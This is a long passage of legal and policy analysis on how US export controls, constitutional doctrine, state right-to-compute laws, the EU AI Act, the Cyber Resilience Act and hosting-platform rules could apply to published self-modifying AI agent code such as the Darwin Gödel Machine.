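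The law would also have to specify which changes need approval. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, the Polyglot run that tests 120 edits first generates at least 288 proposals and returns only one agent. The law could require a person to approve every proposal, every tested edit, or only the final agent. Approving only the final agent is by far the easiest, but the agent will have rewritten itself many times before anyone reviews it.

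A drafter could avoid having to prove a negative by replacing the approval rule with a duty to isolate the program and keep records:

> A person who runs software that calls an AI model to change its own code or a copy of that code, and keeps the changed code for later tasks, must (1) prevent the software from reaching any computer without the authorisation of that computer's owner, and (2) keep a record of each change and its test results for one year.

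The prosecution would then have to show that the program changed itself and that the sandbox or the record was missing. A defendant could forge a record, but inventing code changes, times and test results that fit together takes more work than claiming to have pressed a key. The Darwin team could comply with little extra effort because it already kept such a record.

This redraft drops the requirement for human approval, so a person could legally run the loop without reading what it wrote. It is also no easier to enforce against someone nobody suspects.

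### The argument for a right to compute

The constitutional objection to version B is that people increasingly use computation to express themselves. *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, considers a hypothetical law that prohibits training or using AI models above a certain size. Supporters would say that the law regulates computation and affects expression only incidentally. Opponents could reply that people use generative AI mainly to make text, images, music and video, so restricting the computation also restricts expression.

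The article accepts that some computation is not expressive. Writing the software for a driverless car can be expressive, but the computation that steers the car through city streets is purely functional.

Supreme Court decisions on other subjects support both sides. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A government therefore can't avoid the First Amendment by regulating only the materials that speakers need. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookshop that customers used for prostitution. The closure also stopped book sales, but the law was aimed at prostitution.

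Version B is more like the law in *Arcara*. A user can still have an agent write essays, songs or programs, and needs to approve changes only when the agent rewrites itself. Researchers have a better objection, because they run the loop to get results to publish, but a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most. Version B should do well under that test, because it lets researchers run the same experiment in a sandbox.

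A cap on all large AI computation would be harder to defend, since it would also affect people who use the models to write or make art.

### State right-to-compute laws and federal pre-emption

A state can protect computing more strongly than the First Amendment does. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act limits government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. A restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is close to strict scrutiny. The government would therefore need good evidence that self-modifying agents are dangerous to justify even a rule about running them.

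The meaning of "lawful purposes" is open to dispute. If version B makes running an unapproved loop a crime, a prosecutor could argue that doing so is no longer a lawful purpose. That reading would let the state avoid the Act by criminalising whatever it wanted to restrict, so a judge might well reject it.

The Act is an ordinary statute, as any other state's copy would be, so a later legislature can amend it or pass an exception. It is more useful against a city or a state agency, which can't change it. It also can't block a federal law, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

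Federal law could override a state's restriction on agents under a principle called pre-emption. Congress has considered overriding state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, so the task force must persuade judges that each law it challenges is invalid.

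Newer proposals would override at least some state laws. Section 121 of Obernolte's June 2026 U.S. House discussion draft is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". The draft has no legal force. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on 3 August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns non-consensual sexual images. At least three pending bills on the list would override state law, but only on subjects such as digital copies of a person's likeness or an artist's style.

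If Congress enacted a rule limited to model development, a state could argue that version B survives. Under the definition in Obernolte's draft, a scaffold is not a model, and most self-modifying agents change only their scaffolds. The argument would fail for an agent that retrains its own model, as Irregular's did, because retraining is plainly model development.

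## Using export controls on code that anyone can download

Export law already restricts some software that people post on the internet, so the federal government might not need a new statute to control self-modifying agents. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most American goods and software that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change the rules without first asking for public comment.

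An exporter has to work through three questions:

1. Is the item "subject to the EAR"? An item can be a physical product, software or technology, which here means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product.
2. How does the Commerce Control List classify it? Each entry has a five-character control number. In 5D002, the number for encryption software, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, the D for software and the 002 for the particular entry. Items that are subject to the rules but not on the list are called EAR99.
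3. Does this export need a licence? That depends on the classification, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. EAR99 software can go to most countries without one.

The first question is whether the item and activity are subject to the EAR. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, states that a person has no obligations under them if the item and activity are not.

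### Where a public repository drops out

The Darwin Gödel Machine was developed in Canada and Japan, but the EAR apply to every item located in the United States, so they could cover a copy on an American server. However, the rules exclude "published" software. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, defines this as software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" and lists posting on a public website as an example. The repository is therefore not subject to the EAR.

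This exclusion can favour the less careful publisher. Suppose a researcher approves each person who asks to download a loop and makes them promise not to share it. That probably doesn't count as publishing under the exclusion, so the EAR apply. Another researcher who lets anyone download the same code has no export duties.

A public repository without an open-source licence is a less clear case, because copyright law limits what people may do with their copies. But the rule's other examples include documents from public libraries, and most library books are under copyright, so copyright alone probably doesn't count as a restriction.

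The EAR also lets researchers send a draft to foreign co-authors or journal editors before publication if they intend to make the work public once a journal accepts it. A separate exclusion covers software that comes from fundamental research and that its developers intend to publish. If they decide to keep it proprietary, BIS treats it as subject to the EAR from then on.

A company's private self-modification loop is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but no entry on the control list describes self-modifying agents. Unless the loop contains something that is on the list, such as a controlled hacking tool, it is classified as EAR99 and rarely needs an export licence.

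The Bureau of Industry and Security could add self-modifying agents to its export control list. It could also withhold the exclusion for published software, as it already does for some encryption code and for files used to make guns.

### An email for encryption code

In January 2000, while Bernstein's challenge to encryption licensing was still in court, the government relaxed its rules for published source code. The rule's text, in EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, presents the change partly as a response to the "open source" approach to software development.

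Publishers no longer need permission to make encryption source code public. According to BIS guidance, such code is not subject to the EAR once someone has sent a notification by email. Magicsplat's *Export Controls (EAR) on Open Source Software*, a developer's blog post, quotes the rule, which requires the email to go to BIS and to an official who coordinates encryption requests. Since March 2021, publishers have had to send it only for non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. Publishing an agent that contacts its model provider through ordinary web encryption therefore requires no notice.

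A similar notice duty for self-modifying agents would be much easier to run than a licence to publish. Under the encryption rule, a publisher who has reported an internet address does not have to report again each time the code there changes, so a project with several changes a day would not create a backlog. A notice is also closer to the registration the Second Circuit accepted for the sellers of Recurrence than to a system of approval.

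But a notice doesn't stop anyone from publishing or downloading the code. Officials would get a list of web addresses that leaves out forks and publishers who ignored the duty to notify. They could probably find most of the same repositories by searching GitHub.

The EAR also contain a stricter model, under which putting certain encryption software online counts as an export unless the publisher takes precautions. A website can check whether a visitor's internet address belongs to a foreign government, warn the visitor about export controls and require a statement that the software is not for government use. A hobbyist can't add these checks to a public GitHub repository, and a foreign official could get past them by using a home connection and making a false statement.

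### Files that are ready to print

The exception for gun files follows a long dispute between Defense Distributed and the State Department. In May 2013, the company posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. The department controlled such files under its own export rules for weapons and told the company to remove them while officials decided whether it needed a licence. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and other websites kept copies.

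Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The following year, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused by two votes to one to let the company publish its files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the company could still publish later if it won, but nobody could take back files published in the meantime if it lost. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files.

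The department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. A group of states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission just before it was due to take effect.

In January 2020, the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's rules to the EAR. The EAR's exclusion for published software would have left the gun files unrestricted, so BIS wrote an exception. Software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR when someone posts it online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine. The states challenged this transfer too, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had not allowed courts to review it. None of these rulings settled whether the government can require a licence to post gun files.

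A drafter could adapt the exception as follows:

Some software calls an AI model to change its own code or a copy of it, and keeps the changed code for later tasks. Such software remains subject to the EAR when someone posts it online in ready-to-run form.

The phrase "ready to run" is a less useful limit here than "ready for insertion" is for guns. Turning a drawing of a gun part into a printable file takes real work, so a lot of technical discussion falls outside the gun rule. A Python repository is ready to run as soon as the user installs it and adds the account key for a commercial model. If code without a key doesn't count as ready, the exception covers almost nothing, because publishers don't give away their keys. Otherwise, it covers nearly every working repository of this kind, including those that researchers publish so that others can check their results.

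The adapted exception would make the code subject to the EAR, but BIS would still have to decide which destinations need a licence. People in every country can download a public repository, so a licence requirement for even a few countries would force the publisher to screen visitors, apply for a licence or take the code down. The trial judge in *Bernstein* struck down this kind of rule as a prior restraint.

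### The eight-year argument over intrusion software

The closest precedent for a control on agent code is the Wassenaar Arrangement's control on "intrusion software". The Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on common export-control lists and write them into their own laws. In December 2013, after reports that governments had used commercial spyware against dissidents, the group added the tools behind such attacks to its lists.

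The definition of intrusion software covers software designed to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools or to defeat its protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. The entry controls the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It does not control the software itself, as doing so would have made any victim who travelled abroad with an infected laptop an exporter.

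BIS proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence to export the covered tools anywhere except Canada, and BIS would normally have refused applications for tools that helped exploit undisclosed software flaws.

The proposal drew more than 250 comments, most of them critical. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing a working attack and sending it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the proposal, that message could have needed a licence, and so could a conversation between an American engineer and a foreign colleague in the same office. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

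BIS withdrew the plan, and American negotiators went back to the Wassenaar group. In 2017, the group narrowed the entry and excluded technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. BIS published a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022 and includes a broad licence exception for most destinations. The remaining restrictions mainly concern government users and some other recipients in countries of concern, and exporters who know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's authorisation.

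The technical definition hardly improved over those eight years. Defensive and offensive tools do the same things, so the negotiators made the control workable by adding conditions about purpose and recipient. Self-modifying agents would present the same difficulty. A control that described only the mechanism would cover a university group that sends a private self-modification loop to a partner abroad. A control that exempted research would exempt most current exchanges. The remaining targets would be foreign governments and people who plan to break into computers, and a rule about purpose could cover them without mentioning self-modification.

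The process is also slow. If work on a control for self-modifying code had begun when STOP appeared in autumn 2023 and taken as long, the control would take effect around the start of 2032.

Neither the 2015 proposal nor the 2021 rule covered published software, so even with a perfect definition of self-modifying code, export controls would not apply to code in a public repository unless BIS also changed the exclusion for published software.

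### Model weights and a letter to Anthropic

BIS faced the same choice about published material when it tried to control AI models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which mainly concerned chips, created control number 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry excluded weights that met the EAR's definition of published. It also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model, so each larger open release would have narrowed the control.

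BIS believed that no existing model met the threshold. Even if a model had met it, the control would not necessarily have covered other code, such as a scaffold. An agent that retrained a published model, as Irregular's did, would also have stayed outside the control in practice. The rule allowed additional training of up to 10^25 operations, or 10% of the training total if that was higher, and a hobbyist's retraining run uses far less.

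In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule remained in the regulations, although people often call this announcement the rescission. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. Pillsbury considered the AI Diffusion Rule still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed the entry for model weights.

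Between those events, the Commerce Department found a faster method. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to its foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the letter as relying on two novel claims, that an AI model is an item subject to the EAR and that giving someone access to it is an export. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

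A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards and that the government never published any of this in the Federal Register, its official journal for regulations.

For almost three weeks, no self-improvement loop that relied on Fable could run, wherever its user lived, even though the loop's code was still free to download. This is probably the strongest effect export control has had on such agents so far, and it came from a restriction on the model, which worked because one company controlled the servers. A similar letter would not have affected the Mendel Gödel Machine, which ran on a downloaded Qwen model.

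A letter to a hobbyist about a public repository would also have a weaker legal basis. One of the two powers the department cited applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published code is not. The other, from the 2018 Act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies. To use that power here, the government would have to persuade a court that it covers code that BIS's own regulations exclude.

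The November rule restricts computing power instead. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

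The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, rates about 16,000. Eight of them, the number of processors in the Mendel run, would total about 128,000, so a data centre could host more than ninety such runs at once before reaching the threshold. The rule is meant for companies that train very large models, and self-modification of a scaffold takes too little computing power to come near the threshold.

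### European rules and a Chinese draft

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 treats published code much as the EAR do. Its control list doesn't apply to software "in the public domain", which it defines as software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. The definition specifies that copyright restrictions don't take software out of the public domain, a point the EAR leave open. The exclusion also covers published encryption software, and publishers don't have to notify anyone. Self-modifying agent code in a public repository is therefore no more subject to European export controls than to American ones, and the EU regulation has no exception like the American one for gun files that a drafter could use as a model.

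China may tighten its export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October 2026 that would add 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. While the draft is pending, exporters must register exports of these technologies. This applies, for example, when a Chinese company licenses its technology abroad, but it is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model. Officials could treat an open release as an export, because an open licence extends to everyone, including people abroad.

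A Chinese restriction on open models would matter for self-modifying agents mainly because the Mendel Gödel Machine, the best evidence that a self-modification loop can work without a commercial provider, used Qwen, a Chinese model. The restriction could reduce the supply of future open models, but it would not remove Qwen from computers that already have it.

### Unpublished code and technical help

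Export controls apply more readily to private code than to code anyone can download. The table shows how the EAR apply to several ways of sharing a self-modifying agent, and what would change if BIS added such agents to the control list.

| What someone in the United States does | Current rules | With a new entry on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the loop in a public repository | Outside the EAR | Still outside, unless BIS also changes the published-software rule |
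| Sends a draft to a foreign co-author, for a paper they intend to publish | Outside the EAR | Still outside |
| Emails a company's private loop to an office abroad | Covered, but rarely needs a licence | Licence needed for the destinations BIS chooses |
| Shows the private source code to a foreign colleague in the same building | Covered, but rarely needs a licence | Licence may be needed, depending on the colleague's nationality |
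| Gives that colleague only a compiled version | Not an export | Not an export |

Letting a foreign person in the United States read controlled source code is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to object code, because someone who can only run a program learns less about how to build one. Agent programs in Python usually have no separate object code, so a colleague who can run one can normally read its source code.

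A new entry on the control list would therefore mostly affect companies and laboratories with foreign staff, which already have people who handle export rules. It would also give them a reason to publish their agent code, since code in a public repository would be exempt and they would not have to apply for licences.

The EAR regulate some activities as well as items. US persons, wherever they are, may need a licence to support work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to support the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries. These rules can apply even when the item is not subject to the EAR. An American who helped one of these agencies install the Darwin Gödel Machine and adapt it to the agency's systems could need a licence for the help, although the agency could download the program without one.

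## Fitting a restriction around the European Union's open-source exemptions

The EU has no law about self-modifying software, but two of its regulations already cover much of the AI and software supplied in Europe. The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for the riskier ones. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), also from 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Both bind publishers outside the EU who supply its market, so they can apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine despite its Canadian and Japanese origins. Both also exempt some open-source software, and a restriction on hobbyists' code would have to change or work around those exemptions.

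### Whether a scaffold is an AI system

The AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice, because the Act regulates AI systems rather than particular ways of building them. A working agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1): a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings.

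A scaffold on its own is harder to classify because it infers nothing until someone connects a model. The Act also mentions "tools, services, processes, or components", which describes a library of agent parts quite well. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's repository is more than a library. It lacks only a connection to a model, so a regulator could reasonably call it an incomplete AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces much of the confusion about who has duties under the Act to such unclear boundaries.

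A scaffold contains no weights, so it is not a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. A published scaffold is therefore either a system or a component, and the Act has an open-source exemption for each.

### The exemption for open-source systems

Article 2(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts AI systems "released under free and open-source licences" from the Act, with three exceptions. A public repository without a licence doesn't qualify. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, neither does code that its publisher monetises, for example by selling support.

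Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), another law firm's guide, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". The exceptions are:

- High-risk systems. These are safety components of regulated products, or systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. If someone offered schools the olympiad grader that Hyperagents evolved, it would probably be high-risk.
- Practices that Article 5 prohibits. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material.
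- Systems with transparency duties under Article 50. An agent that deals directly with people has to make clear that it is an AI, and a system that generates text or images has to mark its output. A literal reading of "text" might include source code.

The exemption in Article 2(12) makes little difference to most self-modifying agents. If a system fits none of the exceptions to it, the Act places hardly any duties on the system's providers and deployers (those who supply it and those who use it professionally), even if the code is secret. The main remaining duty is Article 4, which since the Omnibus only requires them to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate systems for them, and a hobbyist has no staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. If the EU repealed Article 2(12), the Darwin Gödel Machine's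 publishers would have almost nothing new to do.

### Research, tools and models

Article 2(6) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Darwin team's own run fits this description. A company that downloads the same code to improve a commercial product can't rely on the exclusion, because research is no longer the only purpose.

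Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, though not testing in real-world conditions. The provision is written as if development ends before use begins, but an agent that rewrites itself while doing its owner's everyday work is being developed and used at the same time. Since the owner has already put it into service, the exclusion probably no longer applies.

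If a scaffold counts as a component, Article 25(4) applies. It requires a company that builds a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each component supplier, setting out the information and technical help the supplier will provide. Suppliers who offer tools or components to the public under an open-source licence are exempt. The maintainer of an open-source agent framework therefore has no duty under Article 25(4) to a recruitment company that builds a hiring tool on it. The Omnibus kept this exemption and made it more valuable by making breaches of Article 25(4) subject to fines. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) quotes a recital under which regulators need only encourage open-source developers to document their work.

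Article 53(2) exempts providers of open general-purpose models from preparing the technical documentation that other providers must give to regulators and to developers who use their models. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* shows. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because published weights reveal little about copyright compliance or the data.

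Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and its provider must test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The exemption rests on the idea that an open release already gives people much of the information the paperwork would contain. That reasoning doesn't extend to safety testing, because letting anyone inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it safer, and the provider can't recall the weights after release.

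The Qwen model behind the Mendel Gödel Machine is very likely below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. It uses about 3 billion of its weights at a time, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of text. By that estimate, the developer would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers have generally reported using. The strictest duties on models therefore don't apply to the kind of model that someone can run at home.

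### When the agent changes itself after release

A system that modifies itself doesn't automatically become a new AI system, because the Act's definition of an AI system already covers systems that adapt after deployment. The Act attaches consequences to a "substantial modification" only if the system is high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 25(1)(b), whoever makes such a modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

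Changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. A provider could document that an agent may adjust a prompt within certain limits, but nobody could have listed the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits in advance. If a school uses an exam-marking agent that rewrites its own scaffold, an edit that changes how the agent marks answers may well be substantial.

The agent can't become the provider, since a provider has to be a person or an organisation. If the school switched self-modification on, it is the most likely candidate. If the agent arrived with self-modification already running, the school could argue that the seller built it into the product and should stay responsible, but the Act doesn't settle this.

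When an AI system's provider changes, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. A maintainer whose agent is not high-risk can avoid this duty with one line in a readme file clearly stating that nobody should change the agent into a high-risk system.

Self-modification could also end a system's grace period. High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that rewrites its scaffold could make such a change without anyone deciding to.

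Researchers disagree about which changes to an AI system should count as substantial. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* summarises a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify changes to system prompts as insubstantial and major retraining as substantial. This classification would leave out some of the edits that self-modifying agents make, even though the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from changes to the scaffold alone. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies could exploit such a distinction by steering a model with prompts instead of retraining it. By contrast, *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that anyone who wraps an open-weight model in an agent loop and connects it to a live database has fundamentally altered the system. The benchmark results support that view, at least for scaffolds that let a model act by itself.

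### Commercial activity under the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA covers software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. This includes charging for the software and, according to the recitals, charging more than cost for support, using the software as a platform to sell other services, demanding personal data for unrelated purposes, and accepting donations that exceed the project's costs. Regular releases don't make a project commercial, and neither does financial support from companies that use it. People who contribute code to someone else's open-source project have no duties under the CRA.

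A platform that only hosts repositories isn't supplying the software on the market. Its duties to deal with illegal material come from a different law, the Digital Services Act.

The European Commission adopted guidance on these rules on 27 July 2026, after publishing a draft in March, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the guidance treats freely available open-source software as generally outside the CRA but counts paid enterprise editions as commercial. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), expects national authorities to consult it.

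The CRA has a lighter category between volunteers and manufacturers for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturers. Their main duty, set out in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, is to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. Stewards must also cooperate with authorities and report some security problems, but they can't be fined under the CRA. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) notes that the role is new and that many questions about responsibility remain open.

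Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. For an exploited vulnerability, they must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. The manufacturer of a self-modifying agent may never reach that point, because the flaw could exist only in one customer's copy, in code that the copy wrote.

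The CRA has its own definition of substantial modification, which includes software updates that change the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen or that increase the security risk. Routine security fixes don't usually count, but new features can, and many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits were new features. The rule applies only if the modified version is also made available on the market, so an agent that rewrites itself on a user's computer doesn't trigger it, but a company that sells the evolved version may count as its manufacturer.

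### Three publishers

Suppose a hobbyist in Lyon publishes a self-improvement loop under an open-source licence, spends €2,000 a year on testing it and receives €1,500 in donations. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) doesn't apply, because the donations don't exceed the costs and the hobbyist isn't trying to make a profit. The hobbyist can't be an open-source software steward under the CRA either, since only organisations can. The AI Act also requires a commercial activity before a system counts as placed on the market, so the hobbyist probably hasn't placed one there. Even if they had, Article 2(12) would exempt an ordinary coding agent.

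If donations rose to €30,000, the position under the CRA would be less clear. The recitals treat donations above cost as a possible sign of commercial activity, but they also exclude donations accepted without the intention of making a profit. They don't specify whether a volunteer's own time counts as a cost. If it does, 600 hours of work at €50 an hour would account for the whole sum.

A non-profit foundation that hosts an agent framework, pays two maintainers and expects companies to build products on the framework is probably a steward under the CRA. Its cybersecurity policy has to deal with vulnerabilities in the framework, but nothing requires it to remove a self-improvement loop. Under the AI Act, the framework is most naturally a set of tools, so Article 25(4) exempts the foundation from written agreements with companies that use it in high-risk systems. If the foundation also released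 a finished agent under its own name, it would have to rely on Article 2(12) instead.

The last publisher is a company that puts its agent's code on GitHub and sells subscriptions to a hosted version. A service that runs entirely on the company's servers is generally outside the CRA, and a separate directive on network security covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers. But if customers install a program that can't work without software on those servers, the CRA covers the program and the server software together. The free code is probably covered too, because the company uses it to attract paying customers. As a manufacturer, the company has to assess security risks, fix vulnerabilities and, in most cases, support the product for at least five years.

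Under the AI Act, the company is a provider and can't claim the open-source exemption for a service it sells. Losing the exemption adds few duties, because a coding agent is not high-risk. The company must comply with Article 4 and whatever Article 50 requires.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. It left the AI Act's general application date unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. The table shows how the main dates in both laws apply to the three publishers.

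| Applies from | Duty | Effect on the three publishers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: original prohibitions and AI literacy | The company must support its staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties on providers of general-purpose models | None, unless one of them releases its own model |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: general application, including Article 50 | The company, and possibly the others if their agents deal directly with people or generate content |
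| 11 September 2026 | CRA: reporting by manufacturers | The company |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: new bans on sexual material; marking of output by systems already on the market before August 2026 | Only if an agent generates such content |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | None, unless one of them offers an agent for such a use |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA: most remaining duties | The company as manufacturer, the foundation as steward |
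| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | None |

### Whether the exemptions leave a gap

The exemptions can leave nobody with a duty to test a loop or run it in a sandbox, even if it could damage a stranger's computer. For example, a hobbyist might publish a loop without any commercial activity, a platform might host it, and a second hobbyist might download it and run it at home. The CRA applies to none of them, and the AI Act exempts people from its duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

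*Mind The Gap* attributes the problem to a more basic feature of the AI Act, its reliance on a system's "intended purpose". An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its developer can't foresee them all. Self-modification makes them even harder to foresee, because the code that chooses the steps also changes.

The usual defence of the exemptions is that volunteers would stop publishing without them. Open-source organisations made this argument when the Commission proposed the CRA in 2022, and Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act* quotes their warning of a "chilling effect on open source software development". A person who earns nothing from a project has no budget for a conformity assessment and can avoid needing one by making the repository private, which prevents everyone else from inspecting the code.

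The CRA instead requires companies that build open-source components into commercial products to check them first, for example by looking for known vulnerabilities, and to tell the maintainer about any they find. This makes sense for ordinary software, where most of the harm comes through products, but it doesn't address an agent loop that people download and run directly.

Defenders of the AI Act's open-source exemption have the better case, because removing it would burden volunteers without restricting self-modification. Even a paid, closed coding agent that rewrites itself isn't high-risk under the Act. Self-modification goes unrestricted mainly because of how the Act defines its risk categories, and restricting it would take a new rule about self-modifying agents.

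### Adding a rule to Article 5

Article 5 is the obvious place for such a rule, since the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) doesn't cover prohibited practices. The Commission can extend the list of high-risk uses without new legislation, but only within areas already on the list, and self-modification isn't one of them. Changing Article 5 takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. They can move fairly quickly once they agree. For example, the bans on sexual material apply a little over four months after the Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal.

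A single member state would have more trouble. The AI Act generally prevents member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act authorises the restriction, and the Cyber Resilience Act stops them from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for products it covers. A government could argue that these limits don't apply to code outside both regulations. If so, the exemptions would leave hobbyists more exposed to national bans than companies are. The government would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

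The new bans cover systems made for the prohibited purpose, but also systems that foreseeably produce the material and lack reasonable safeguards. A clause on self-modifying agents could borrow that second test:

> No person shall place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that changes its own code or a copy of that code, and keeps the changed code for later tasks, if unauthorised access to other computers is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it.

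This clause covers accidents, unlike the American redraft that required criminal intent. It would still not apply to the two hobbyists unless the drafter also covered non-commercial publication and private use.

The safeguards are a bigger difficulty. Under the new bans, a provider has to consider whether users could foreseeably get around a safeguard without significant technical modification. Users can switch off a published loop's sandbox, so if regulators applied the test strictly, the clause would ban publishing almost every open-source loop it covers. If they accepted a sandbox that is on by default, careful researchers could publish as they do now, but so could anyone else who left the setting on.

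## Getting a hosting platform to remove a repository

A hosting platform can remove a repository the same day someone reports it, without new legislation. GitHub, GitLab and Hugging Face are private companies, so the First Amendment doesn't limit what they remove. They apply their own terms of service, which they wrote mainly with malware in mind and which fit self-modifying agents poorly.

### What the three platforms forbid

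GitHub bans the use of its platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", such as delivering malicious programs to victims. Technical harms include downtime, data loss and physical damage. The ban applies only if the content had no dual-use purpose before the abuse, meaning it wasn't also useful to defenders or researchers. Self-modifying agent code written to raise a benchmark score had a legitimate purpose before any abuse, so the ban doesn't cover it.

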